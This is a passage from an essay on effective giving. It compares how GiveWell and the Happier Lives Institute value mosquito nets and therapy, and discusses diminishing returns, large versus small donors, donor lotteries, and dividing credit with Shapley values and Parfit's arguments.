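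The Happier Lives Institute estimated in 2023 that bednets produce between 7 and 90 WELLBYs per $1,000, depending on one's philosophical views. Those views differ partly on how bad it is to die, and the Institute's *The elephant in the bednet* compares three positions. Deprivationists say death is bad because of the life a person misses, so saving the youngest matters most. The time-relative interest account gives more weight to older children than to infants, and Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies.

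The other disagreement is over the neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. Suppose a net saves a child who will live another 60 years at 4 out of 10. If the neutral point is 0, the child gains 240 WELLBYs, but if it is 2 the gain is 120, and if it is 4 there is no gain. We can't find the neutral point by surveying how satisfied people are, although asking them at what level life stops being worth living might help.

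The table gives each evaluator's estimates as multiples of cash transfers. It shows GiveWell's view of StrongMinds as reported in 2023 by McGuire, a researcher at the Institute.

| | GiveWell | Happier Lives Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1 | 1 |
| Mosquito nets | 16 (2026) | 1 to 11 (2023) |
| StrongMinds | 2.3 (2023) | 5.3 (2026) |

By GiveWell's figures, nets do about seven times as much good per dollar as therapy. By the Institute's, they could do between a fifth as much and twice as much. The figures come from different years, so the exact ratios mean little, but which charity ranks higher depends on the evaluator.

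The units explain some of this. Plant and colleagues report that doubling someone's income is associated with about 0.2 extra points of life satisfaction in rich countries. If the same holds in poor countries, GiveWell's weight of 2.3 doublings for a year lost to disability is worth about 0.46 WELLBYs. Depression alone is associated with a loss of 1.3 points, nearly three times as much. A charity that treats depression will therefore look much better in WELLBYs than under GiveWell's weights, even if both evaluators agree about how many people recover.

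They also disagreed about the facts. In 2023 GiveWell estimated that each StrongMinds treatment produced 1.8 WELLBYs, and the Institute estimated 10.5. Later that year the Institute cut its estimate to 2.15 after adding more trials and correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. Its current estimate is 1.80, the same as GiveWell's in 2023. StrongMinds would have fallen further in the ranking if the therapy had not become much cheaper to deliver.

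There are reasons to trust GiveWell's process more than the Institute's. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, relied on GiveWell but not yet on the Institute. Giving What We Can wanted clearer criteria and more consistent assumptions from the Institute, though it thought the Institute's charities might well be better than GiveWell's for donors who share the Institute's outlook. By November 2026 the Institute had paused its recommendation of Friendship Bench, a Zimbabwean therapy charity that had been one of its two top choices, while it reassessed the charity.

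### How widely charities differ

Plant and colleagues collected 24 estimates of the cost of a WELLBY from four evaluators. The 19 they charted range from $9, for a campaign against lead in Ghanaian cosmetics, to $8,691, for a British charity that mentors schoolchildren through football, a 942-fold difference. The five most cost-effective charities all work in poorer countries and average $18 per WELLBY, while the seven British ones average $2,553, or 142 times as much. Updated charts on the Institute's website cover 30 charities and include guide dogs for blind people in Britain, which cost more than 4,000 times as much per WELLBY as the lead campaign.

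These extremes aren't very reliable. Nobody has run a randomised trial of the lead campaign, and Plant and colleagues rate the relevance of its evidence as low. Their guide dog estimate is a rough calculation from three limited studies. Only three charities in the chart have had the deepest level of analysis, and a WELLBY costs 6.4 times as much at the most expensive of them as at the least expensive. But all three work in poor countries, and the Institute chose to study therapy because it looked promising, so the real spread among charities is almost certainly larger.

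The gap is also very large when measured without happiness scales. The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, which rescues people at sea around Britain, reported saving 269 lives in 2023 and spent £242.6 million ($303.3 million), or about $1.13 million a life. GiveWell estimates that nets in Congo save a life for $4,100, about 275 times less. Lifeboats also reassure sailors who never need them, and most of the people they rescue aren't infants, but differences like these seem unlikely to explain a factor of 275.

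The public expects charities to differ little in effectiveness. Plant and colleagues cite research in which donors predicted that the best charities helping the world's poor would be 1.5 times as effective as average ones. When the Happier Lives Institute (2025) asked 2,000 people about charities in general, the average guess was 3 times. Experts in another survey accepted a figure of 100 times.

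Both the public and experts may be wrong about how much charities that help the world's poor differ in cost-effectiveness. Among charities in poorer countries, a WELLBY costs from $9 through the lead campaign to $132 through cash transfers, a factor of 14. That is far more than the public believes and much less than experts do, though cash transfers are a well-run programme and the average charity may be a good deal worse. The factor of 100 is easier to find between a good charity in a poor country and a typical one in a rich country, mainly because a dollar is worth so much more to poor people.

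### Which charity, or which giver

In the running example, the 10,000 households lose 2.4 per cent as much welfare as the recipients gain. If they gave their $10 million to a charity that does five times as much good per dollar as the large donor's, they would do almost five times as much good as the large donor, even after subtracting their own losses.

The difference is even larger in WELLBYs. By the Institute's figures, $10 million in cash transfers produces about 75,500 WELLBYs, and the same sum spent on therapy produces about 404,000, if StrongMinds could use that much at once. The 10,000 households together lose about 50 WELLBYs by giving the money, or perhaps 150 if three people in each household feel the loss equally. Choosing therapy over cash therefore matters thousands of times more than choosing who pays. If the households gave to British charities of the kind Plant and colleagues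 studied, they would produce only about 3,900 WELLBYs, far fewer than the large donor could produce by giving cash.

This holds even for recipients on $30,000 a year. In that case, the large donor's gift does about twice as much net good, but the households' gifts would do more if they went to a charity twice as effective. So the large donor's gift is better mainly if the donor picks a better charity.

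### Who chooses better

No one publishes American giving by both cause and donor wealth, which would make it easy to settle whether large or ordinary donors choose better. Giving USA's published totals combine all donors. According to Uchida (2026), in *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*, religious organisations received 23 per cent of the money in 2025, human services 15 per cent, education 14 per cent and grantmaking foundations 12 per cent. Arts charities received 4 per cent, as did charities for the environment and animals. Congregations probably depend more on ordinary members, and less on rich donors, than universities and museums do.

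Recent changes are consistent with that guess. Stanczykiewicz (2026) points out in *The Giving USA 2026 Report Deserves a Closer Look* that giving to education grew especially fast in 2025, while giving to religion was almost flat after inflation. That year's growth owed a lot to strong financial markets, which mostly benefit people who own shares. But as far as anyone can measure, neither religion nor universities would rank high in WELLBYs per dollar, so a shift from one to the other is weak evidence of which donors choose better.

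The largest gifts show more clearly where rich donors send their money, at least at first. Bloomberg, Gates and Buffett gave a combined $9.3 billion to their affiliated foundations in 2025, almost half of all the megagifts. A gift to a foundation does no good until the foundation spends it, and the totals by cause don't show what the money buys. Scott, by contrast, gave directly to many charities working on different causes.

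Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have clearly chosen well by GiveWell's standards. Of the $276 million for nets in Congo, $212 million came from their foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving (2026). The remaining $64 million came from GiveWell, whose fund for its top charities takes donations from anyone. Coefficient Giving has also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it calls a one-off increase (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

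That $1 billion equals only 0.16 per cent of American giving, so the couple can't be typical of rich donors. They can afford a staff to compare charities, but this advantage is limited because GiveWell publishes its research for free, and a household that gives $1,000 to its fund can pay for the same nets at the same price. The household is more likely to lack a reason to compare charities than the means to do it. Someone who believes the best charity is only 1.5 or 3 times as good as the average one will reasonably choose whichever charity they feel closest to.

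Rich donors may feel the same way. They have more to gain from research, though, because a 10 per cent improvement is worth $1 million on $10 million of giving but only $100 on $1,000. This is a reason to expect better choices from them, but there is no good evidence that they usually compare charities more carefully.

### Why the top estimates are probably too high

Anyone who gives to the charity with the highest estimate should expect it to do less good than estimated, because it ranked first partly through error in its favor. Suppose ten charities each produce exactly 10 WELLBYs per $1,000, and an evaluator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 14.6 on average.

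This seems to happen in practice. The Institute says its estimates usually fall as it studies a charity more closely, and the StrongMinds figure dropped from 62 to 30 WELLBYs per $1,000 within a year. In 2023 a quick calculation gave 872 WELLBYs per $1,000 for a charity that lobbies governments to ban lead paint, more than 100 times the figure for cash transfers. The Institute called the evidence very weak and recommended more research before relying on it.

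A simple correction is to shrink the estimated gap between two charities:

expected true ratio = (estimated ratio)^r

Here r is the share of the variation between estimates, on a logarithmic scale, that comes from real differences rather than error. The formula assumes that both the real differences and the errors follow a bell curve on that scale. If half the variation is error, the 942-fold gap shrinks to about 31-fold. Even if three-quarters of it is error, the gap is still more than fivefold, so error makes it harder to tell which charity is best, but the choice still matters.

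### Results that may not transfer

Most estimates rely on trials done years ago or in other places. In trials, vitamin A supplements reduced deaths among young children by 19 per cent on average, but GiveWell now thinks the reduction is between 1 and 11 per cent in the places it models. GiveWell still rates its latest grant for supplements at 25 times the benchmark, partly because it now chooses places where it expects them to help most.

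GiveWell checked its estimates for nets against what happened in Congo, where provinces received nets at different times. Using a national household survey from 2023 and 2024, it compared children born in the year after a net campaign with children born just before it. Child mortality was 1.3 percentage points, or 16 per cent, lower after a campaign, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3. The result is encouraging because it broadly matches GiveWell's prediction, but on its own it would be weak evidence that nets save lives in Congo.

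The survey was more informative about how long nets last. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80 per cent of infants slept under a net soon after a campaign, but only about half did after two years and about 20 per cent after three. Campaigns that come every three years therefore leave many children unprotected for much of the time. As a result, GiveWell is paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. Checking an old estimate against local data can change what a donor buys as well as the estimate itself.

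### Benefits nobody can measure well

The calculation leaves out some benefits. Young children can't reliably report how satisfied they are with life, and climate projects mostly help people who will live later. Plant and colleagues also leave out animal welfare, and list education, research, culture and religion among the things whose benefits are hard to measure. Large charities are hard to evaluate too, because they do so many things. Oxfam ran 727 programmes in 2023, and an evaluator would have to study each of them to estimate what an average dollar does. Plant and colleagues could make even a rough estimate for only two of Britain's hundred largest charities.

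In the Center for Global Development's *Is It Time to Take the "You" Out of Utilitarianism?*, the economist Charles Kenny warns that trying to maximize impact can become "an exercise of looking for keys under the streetlight". Donors focus on problems that researchers have already studied and may miss better opportunities elsewhere. Kenny's example is PEPFAR, the American programme that buys HIV drugs for poorer countries. It was probably not the most effective way to save lives, but it has saved a huge number cheaply, and the realistic alternative was probably no programme at all rather than a better one.

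Kenny argues that focusing on what one donor can achieve requires more precision than social science can supply, because a donor with a modest sum has to find an exceptional use for it to make a noticeable difference to a global problem. Governments have enough money to pay for many good programmes without ranking them exactly, so Kenny would put more effort into changing what governments spend. But a donor deciding where to send $1,000 or $10 million this year still has to choose, and a rough estimate is usually a better guide than none. Such estimates are more useful for ruling out poor choices than for distinguishing among the best few.

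Kenny accepts that nets save lives more cheaply than heart bypasses, and is very sure that an average dollar spent "even not very efficiently" on people in extreme poverty does more good than a dollar spent in a rich country. A donor who believes only that, and ignores every ranking, still has a good reason to give to the poor households in the example instead of a food bank near home.

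## What the size of a gift changes

GiveWell's estimate of what mosquito nets achieve applies to the next dollar a net charity receives, not to every dollar it might receive. A net charity may spend its first million dollars where malaria kills the most children and its tenth million where fewer children die. A vaccine project, by contrast, may achieve nothing with its first million but a great deal with its fiftieth. So the $10 million in the running example could do more or less good depending on how many charities share it.

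The amount each charity receives is easily confused with the number of donors. A large donor can give $1 million to each of ten charities, and 10,000 households can each send $1,000 to the same one, as they might after a television appeal for earthquake victims. MacKenzie Scott is a single donor, but she gave more than $19 billion to more than 2,000 organisations in five years, according to *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025).

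### When the next dollar does less

A programme has diminishing returns when each extra dollar does less good than the one before, usually because it has already used its best opportunities. Suppose the units of good a programme does equal the square root of its funding in dollars. Ten programmes with $1 million each do 1,000 units apiece, or 10,000 in total, while one programme with $10 million does about 3,162. Spreading the money across ten programmes does about 3.2 times as much good, whether it comes from one donor or thousands.

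The square root is only one possible curve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, once guessed that giving ten times as much would do about twice as much good. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) extends that guess into a formula for all sizes of gift, which goes further than Karnofsky did. Open Philanthropy, the funder that has since become Coefficient Giving, used a gentler curve for GiveWell's grants in 2021, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. All of these curves have the same form:

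good done = (funding)^p

A smaller p means that returns diminish faster.

| Curve | p | Good done by ten times the money | Ten $1 million programmes compared with one of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's guess | 0.30 | 2 times | 5 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | 0.625 | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Constant returns | 1 | 10 times | the same |

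Cash transfers to very poor people are close to the bottom row, because there are so many such people that the ten-thousandth recipient needs the money about as much as the first. That is why the problem could be left out of the example until now.

GiveWell's recent growth offers a rough check on Open Philanthropy's curve. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects to direct around $1 billion in 2026. The curve implies that with 2.3 times the money, the last dollar should do about 27 per cent less good. GiveWell lowered its funding threshold by 25 per cent, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. This match is only limited support for the curve, because GiveWell chooses the threshold partly by forecasting its funds and may use a similar model to do so. Coefficient Giving also halved its threshold in 2026, so its least effective new grants will do about half as much good per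 dollar as before.

Some work runs into diminishing returns much sooner than bed nets do. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, illustrate this with invented figures. The first $10 million for nets might do 1,100 times as much good as giving the money to people who earn $50,000 a year, and the next $10 million might do 1,000 times as much. For research into malaria treatments, the multiples might be 2,000 and then 500, because the supply of qualified scientists is limited.

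On those figures, a donor with $20 million should give half to each. That does 24 per cent more good than giving it all to research, even though the first dollars do more good in research. A single donor can decide how to split the whole sum, but twenty thousand households with $1,000 each might all read that research does the most good per dollar and send it twice as much as it can use well, unless someone tells them how much it has already raised.

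### When the first dollars do nothing

Other projects have increasing returns, at least at first, so that each extra dollar does more good than the one before. A vaccine developer has to pay for laboratory work and trials before protecting anyone, and half a trial protects nobody. Suppose a vaccination programme must spend $2 million on preparations and then $10 on each child:

- With $1 million it vaccinates nobody.
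- With $5 million it vaccinates 300,000 children, at $16.67 each.
- With $10 million it vaccinates 800,000 children, at $12.50 each.

Ten such programmes with $1 million each would vaccinate no one, which reverses the square-root result. Most projects probably have both kinds of returns at different sizes, with high start-up costs, then a range where each extra dollar achieves a lot, and then a decline once the easiest children to reach have been vaccinated.

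Projects with a minimum cost suit a large donor, who can pay the whole sum. Households can fund them too, but each household's $1,000 is worthwhile only if enough others give, and no household can be sure they will. Some crowdfunding sites solve this by collecting pledges and returning the money if the total falls short of the target. This works when a project has a known price, as a school building does, but it is harder with research, where nobody knows in advance what success will cost.

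Large donors can also fund projects that will probably fail. If each of ten unrelated research projects has a 10 per cent chance of success, a donor who funds them all has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten thousand households could together fund the same ten projects and have the same chance. But it would be hard to get them to choose those ten, and most would see their own gift fail and might not give to research again.

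### Twenty-two years of plant breeding

The Green Revolution is the usual example of what a patient large donor can do. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation, endowed with an oil fortune, paid $20,000 for a survey of Mexican farming. The next year it spent $192,800 on a laboratory there, and it hired Norman Borlaug (Philanthropy Roundtable, *Green Revolution*). The programme ran until 1965 (Rockefeller Archive Center, *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965*). Mexican wheat yields quadrupled. In its first year in India, Borlaug's wheat produced over 55 bushels an acre, while Indian wheat had been stuck at 11 or 12 (Rockefeller Archive Center, *The Rockefeller Foundation's Agriculture Program in India, 1950s-1960s*).

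The early sums spent on wheat breeding in Mexico were not enormous, even allowing for inflation, but it is hard to imagine several hundred households agreeing in 1943 that this was the best use of their money and still paying for it in 1965.

Size mattered more once the work moved into large research centers. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations joined government aid agencies in funding an international rice institute in the Philippines, which opened in 1960, and a wheat and maize center in Mexico, which opened in 1967. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, note that India's national rice program made at most a few dozen crosses between varieties each year around 1960. The new rice institute averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years. One of its first crosses, made within weeks of the start of breeding, produced the first rice variety to spread on a huge scale.

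Improved varieties became available at different times for different crops, so Gollin and colleagues estimated their effect in 90 developing countries by comparing yields of crops that had them with yields of crops that did not have them yet. The new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income in those countries would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010, and the world would have lost about $83 trillion of output, roughly a year of world output.

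These numbers depend on a model of how farm yields affect the rest of an economy, so the $83 trillion is much less certain than the 44 per cent. Still, the research cost several orders of magnitude less, and no plausible correction would make it a bad investment. The estimate covers the whole effort, including governments and the farmers who passed seed to their neighbors, so it doesn't show how much the foundations achieved on their own.

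The same approach was disappointing elsewhere. In 1967 the research network added two centers, in Nigeria and Colombia, to work on other crops and growing conditions. Improved varieties of cassava and sorghum came later than those of wheat and rice and raised yields only modestly. Much of the developing world gained little from the early breeding work. Money, scientists and patience were evidently not enough where the crop or climate was less suited to the method.

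Also, people choose the Green Revolution as an example because it succeeded. A fair test of large donors would include the long programmes that produced nothing, which few people write about.

### MacKenzie Scott's unrestricted gifts

Most foundations give small grants for particular purposes. Scott's gifts are large, and recipients can spend them on anything, at any pace. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation that advises donors, studied the effects of these gifts for three years. The Center had itself received $10 million from Scott but paid for the study with other donors' money.

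In the summer of 2024, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues surveyed the leaders of 813 organisations that had received gifts from MacKenzie Scott, 43 per cent of those they invited. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 per cent of the recipient's budget for the previous year. The median grant from the larger foundations in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's records is $123,000, about one-fortieth as much.

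Nearly 90 per cent of the leaders said the gift had strengthened their long-term finances moderately or significantly. Of the leaders, 81 per cent reported no problems with the gift and only 2 per cent reported a major one, although other donors often worry that a charity can't handle so much money at once. Half said fundraising had become easier because of the gift, and 13 per cent said it had become harder. About a quarter expected some or a lot of difficulty paying for the new work after Scott's money ran out.

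Tax records, a less subjective source, show that the typical recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50 per cent two years after the gift, compared with about 25 per cent at similar charities without a gift from Scott. Recipients' cash reserves also covered twice as many months of expenses.

But these results are mostly about the charities, not the people they serve. Leaders who have just received $5 million have good reason to be pleased, even if the people they serve are no better off. When they judged their new programmes successful, their most common evidence was the number of people served, which doesn't show whether those people's lives improved. The comparison with similar charities is also imperfect, because Scott's advisers looked for organisations with stable finances and experienced leaders, which might have grown faster anyway.

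The recipients spent the money slowly. Organisations that got their gift in 2020 had typically spent about 60 per cent of it by 2024, and only 15 per cent of all recipients had spent everything. This could reflect diminishing returns, if they had run out of good immediate uses for the money, or ordinary caution by charities that had rarely had any savings. One leader said the gift had paid for the first three-month reserve in the organisation's 50 years.

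### Steady income

A charity that depends on one donor can lose most of its income if that donor stops giving. Suppose every donor has an 80 per cent chance of giving again next year. If one donor gave $10 million, the charity will receive either $10 million or nothing. If 10,000 households gave $1,000 each and decide independently, it can expect $8 million and will almost certainly receive within $120,000 of that. A recession or a scandal would affect many households at once, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but they are very unlikely to all stop in the same year.

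Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell's recommendations is a well-documented case of how much one donor's giving can vary.

| Year | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $100 million |
| 2021 | $300 million |
| 2022 | $350 million, after a tentative plan of $500 million |
| 2023 to 2025 | $100 million a year, after a tentative plan of $500 million for 2023 |
| 2026 | $175 million at first, then $1 billion |

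*2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger 2021) announced the $500 million plans partly to make GiveWell's income more predictable. Within months, a stock market fall had cut the funder's available assets by about 40 per cent. The funder reduced the 2022 figure, even though GiveWell was finding more good uses for money than either had expected. Alexander Berger, who ran the programme, later accepted some responsibility for the resulting funding gap, because news of the $500 million had led some other donors to hold back. Berger and Oehlsen then announced the reduction to $100 million a year, 71 per cent below the 2022 level. The rise in 2026 also depends on what the funder calls "extremely volatile assets".

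Small donors are steadier, at least as a group. In the first half of 2026, the number of Americans who gave $100 or less fell by 4.2 per cent, and the amount they gave fell by about as much. Both declines were far smaller than the 71 per cent fall in a single funding stream, though comparing thousands of charities with one stream somewhat overstates how steady small donors are. De Rita (2026), in *The $617 Billion Illusion Threatening America's Charities*, compares relying on a few large donors to putting a whole portfolio into a handful of assets, which any investment adviser would warn against.

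But steady income can be very small. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) describes a Danish charity promoting plant-based food that invested in fundraising to diversify its income. Its mailing list grew from 18,000 to 30,000 people, and its regular small donations rose by $50,000 a year. Scott's median gift of $5 million, invested at 5 per cent, would bring in $250,000 a year. Some of her recipients put the money into endowments, so a large gift can become steady income if the donor allows it and the charity doesn't spend it.

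A gift's flexibility also depends on its terms. Households seldom attach conditions to a $1,000 gift, so charities can usually spend the money on rent or salaries. Large donors often attach conditions, though Scott has given without them.

### The cost of asking, and of choosing

Small gifts cost more to raise per dollar, because a letter, a phone call or a card payment costs nearly the same whatever the size of the gift. Suppose a charity spends $30 a year on each donor. That is 3 per cent of a household's $1,000 gift, but about 29 per cent of the $105 that the average participant gave on GivingTuesday in 2025.

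For the 10,000 households in the example, the cost comes to $300,000, so only 9,700 poor households would receive $1,000. Under log utility, if raising the large donor's gift cost almost nothing, it would then do between 5 and 6 per cent more net good than the households' gifts, instead of 2.5 per cent. That assumption favours the large donor, because charities also spend money courting rich people, including many who never give.

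A large gift doesn't necessarily reduce fundraising. Two years after receiving Scott's money, the typical organisation was spending 40 per cent more on fundraising, while similar charities were spending about the same as before. The typical recipient's total spending had grown even more, so fundraising probably didn't take up a larger share of it.

The time needed to choose a charity also hardly depends on the size of the gift. If each of the 10,000 households spent five hours comparing charities, they would spend 50,000 hours in total, or about 25 years of full-time work, and much of it would repeat what other households had done. At $20 an hour, their time would be worth $1 million, a tenth of what they gave. The large donor could learn a lot more by hiring three people for a year, or 6,000 hours of work.

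### Pooled funds and donor lotteries

Small donors can avoid much of this duplication by pooling their money and letting someone else choose. GiveWell's funds work this way and have had tens of thousands of donors over nearly two decades. GiveWell says its research team has grown from 38 people to 85 in about two years, and a household that gives $1,000 to one of its funds benefits from the whole team's research. A pooled fund can also pay for a project with a high minimum cost, or commit for several years, because it doesn't depend on any one household.

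Donors to such a fund give up their say over where the money goes, but some pools let donors vote. In the EA Forum's *Donation Election 2025*, contributors and other forum members chose the recipients by ranked-choice vote. Voting keeps the decision with ordinary people, but they then either duplicate each other's research or vote without doing any.

Carl Shulman proposed the donor lottery in 2016, giving the example of a donor who pays $1,000 for a 1 per cent chance of deciding where $99,000 goes. The remaining $1,000 of the $100,000 pot compensates whoever guarantees the money. On average the donor directs almost as much as they put in, but they have to research where to give only if they win, when the sum is large enough to make the research worthwhile.

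If the 10,000 households held one lottery for their whole $10 million, the winner could spend 500 hours choosing where to give it and the group would still save 99 per cent of the time spent choosing. But few households would want to do this, since one of them would control the entire sum. Shulman suggested that small donors use lotteries to reach between $50,000 and $500,000, which is enough to ask charities for proposals but not enough to overwhelm most of them.

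In the first lottery, in January 2017, 18 people put in $45,650, and the winner had contributed $5,050 of it. From 2018, Giving What We Can ran 16 lotteries worth $4.7 million in total, or about $290,000 each. It ended them in 2025 to concentrate on its giving pledge (Giving What We Can, *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*, 2025) and looked for another organisation to take them over. Lotteries work, but they have attracted very little money compared with pooled funds. Many people presumably dislike knowing that their $1,000 will probably go to a cause they didn't choose, even if the odds are fair.

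Donor lotteries can also miss good ideas that only one person has. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* would prefer donors with an unusual project in mind to fund it directly, because it may get no other funding. The same objection applies to pooled funds.

Donor lotteries make a charity's income less predictable. A charity with a budget of $50,000 would much rather have a certain $10,000 from a regular donor than a one-in-ten chance of $100,000, because it could not use the larger sum nearly as well per dollar. So small donors who mainly support one small charity have good reason to keep giving to it directly.

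## Whose gift made the difference

In the running example, each $1,000 helps one poor household no matter who sends it, so nobody has to work out whose gift made the difference. But a clinic or a vaccine trial goes ahead only if enough people pay for it together, which makes it much harder to tell how much of the good each donor did.

### A project that needs $9.5 million

Suppose a vaccination project needs $9.5 million and will achieve nothing with less. One large donor gives $9 million and 1,000 people give $1,000 each, so the project has $10 million. It saves 2,002 lives, a number chosen to make the division come out evenly. That is about $5,000 a life, close to GiveWell's estimates for mosquito nets.

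The simplest way to divide the credit is by dollars. The large donor gave 90 per cent of the money and so gets credit for about 1,802 lives, while each small donor gave 0.01 per cent and gets credit for a fifth of a life.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the gift. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

counterfactual impact = value of the world with the donor − value of the world without the donor

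Without the large donor, the project would have had $1 million and saved nobody, so the donor's counterfactual impact is all 2,002 lives, or 100 per cent. If one small donor had kept their $1,000, the project would still have had $9,999,000 and saved just as many people, so that donor's impact is zero. But if all the small donors had kept their money, the project would have had only $9 million and failed, so as a group they also have an impact of 100 per cent.

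So each of the thousand small donors made no difference individually, but as a group they made all the difference, as did the large donor. Sempere thinks results like this are a reason to use the Shapley value instead, though he admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If the 1,001 donors arrive one at a time in random order, and whoever brings the total to $9.5 million gets credit for the whole project, a donor's Shapley value is their chance of being that person.

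1. The small donors have only $1 million between them, so the total can't reach $9.5 million until the large donor arrives.
2. The large donor completes the total if at least 500 small donors have already arrived, because $9 million plus 500 gifts of $1,000 makes $9.5 million.
3. The number of small donors who arrive before the large donor can be anything from 0 to 1,000, and all 1,001 possibilities are equally likely.
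4. In 501 of them, from 500 to 1,000, the large donor completes the total. The large donor's Shapley value is therefore 501/1001, about 50 per cent, or 1,002 lives.
5. The small donors share the other 500/1001 equally, which gives each of them 1/2002, or one life.

The shares always add up to the total, which avoids double counting, as *Shapley values an introductory example* points out. But they aren't proportional to the amounts given. The small donors' $1 million gets about as much credit as the large donor's $9 million, or about nine times as much per dollar.

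### When every gift is essential

When the project needs $10 million instead, it fails if any one of the 1,001 donors drops out, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 per cent. Adding up their impacts would count the same 2,002 lives 1,001 times. Whoever gives last completes the total, and every donor is equally likely to be last, so each one's Shapley value is 1/1001 of the lives saved, or two lives, whether they gave $1,000 or $9 million.

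| | Large donor | Each small donor | All 1,000 small donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dollars | 90% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Counterfactual impact, $9.5 million needed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley value, $9.5 million needed | 50.05% | 0.05% | 49.95% |
| Counterfactual impact, $10 million needed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value, $10 million needed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Someone who gave $9 million very likely did more than someone who gave $1,000, because the $9 million would have been far harder to replace. The arithmetic showing that the two gifts made the same difference is correct, but it assumes that nobody would have replaced a missing $1,000. In practice the large donor would surely have written another small cheque rather than let $9 million go to waste, and the charity could have asked someone else.

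The result is also very sensitive to the project's exact cost. If the project needs m of the small gifts on top of the $9 million, the large donor's Shapley value is

(1,001 − m) / 1,001

If a large donor gives $9 million of the $10 million raised, the donor's share of the credit depends on how much the project needs. It is 100 per cent if the project needs only $9 million, 90 per cent at $9.1 million (the same as the donor's share of the dollars), half at $9.5 million and almost nothing at $10 million.

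Who counts as a contributor matters just as much. If the project needs $10 million and the large donor gives the $9 million through 9,000 employees, who give $1,000 each, there are 10,000 essential givers, and the employees together get 90 per cent of the credit instead of the 0.1 per cent the large donor would get alone. If the large donor gives directly and the small donors pool their money in one fund, there are only two contributors, and each gets half. Contributions other than money count too. If the $9.5 million project also can't go ahead without one particular nurse, the nurse and the large donor get about 37.5 per cent each, and the small donors' share falls from half to a quarter.

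In his Center for Global Development essay, Charles Kenny argues that we can't "slice up a result into causal percentages" when a collective effort depends on many things that are each necessary but not sufficient. The Shapley value produces percentages, but Kenny seems right that they don't measure anything about the donors, since they change so much even when nobody acts differently. His objection is weaker for cash transfers or mosquito nets, where each extra dollar does about as much good as the last, so dividing credit by dollars given, counterfactual impact or Shapley value produces roughly the same result.

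### Deciding where to give

Dividing the credit also misleads people who haven't given yet. Parfit (1984) made this argument in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the five share the credit equally, each gets credit for saving 20 miners, which is more than ten, so by this measure the fifth person should join. But the four could have saved all the miners without the fifth, so the ten other people die needlessly.

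Equal shares can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose that only four people can reach the platform, and that one of them could save 50 people elsewhere instead. An equal share of the hundred miners is only 25, so on this view that person should leave. The hundred miners then die, and 50 more people die in total than if the person had stayed.

Parfit makes two corrections to the shares. First, the fifth person has to subtract whatever joining takes from the others' shares. The other four would have saved 25 lives each and now save 20 each, so the fifth person's benefit is 20 − (4 × 5), which is zero. Second, in the case where all four are essential, each has to add what they make possible for the other three, and 25 + 75 is 100. After both corrections, each person's share equals the difference they make. Parfit accepts that each of the four then counts as saving a hundred lives, because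 each does so with the others' help.

Maximizing Shapley value leads to the same mistakes as using equal shares. The five rescuers are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 20, or 25 if there are four. If the vaccination project is already certain to get its $9.5 million, a donor with $1,000 should spend it on nets, which would save about a fifth of a life, because joining the project would save nobody. But the Shapley value would credit the donor with a whole life for joining.

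*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's version of the principle: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". That is good advice for choosing a charity, but the essay objects to donors who use the same reasoning to claim too much credit. The $10 million project shows how easily this can happen. If 1,001 donors each report that their gift saved 2,002 lives, every report is true, but a reader who adds them together will greatly overcount the lives saved.

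### Gifts that seem to make no difference

Each small donor to the $9.5 million project can truthfully say that it would have succeeded without their gift, but if more than 500 of them had withheld their gifts for that reason, it would have failed.

In his 1984 book, Parfit compared this kind of situation to a murder in which two people shoot the same victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shot made the outcome worse, but both killers acted wrongly because, Parfit argued, together they harmed the victim. In the same way, people can have a duty to act because they belong to a group whose acts together help others. He defined that group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently.

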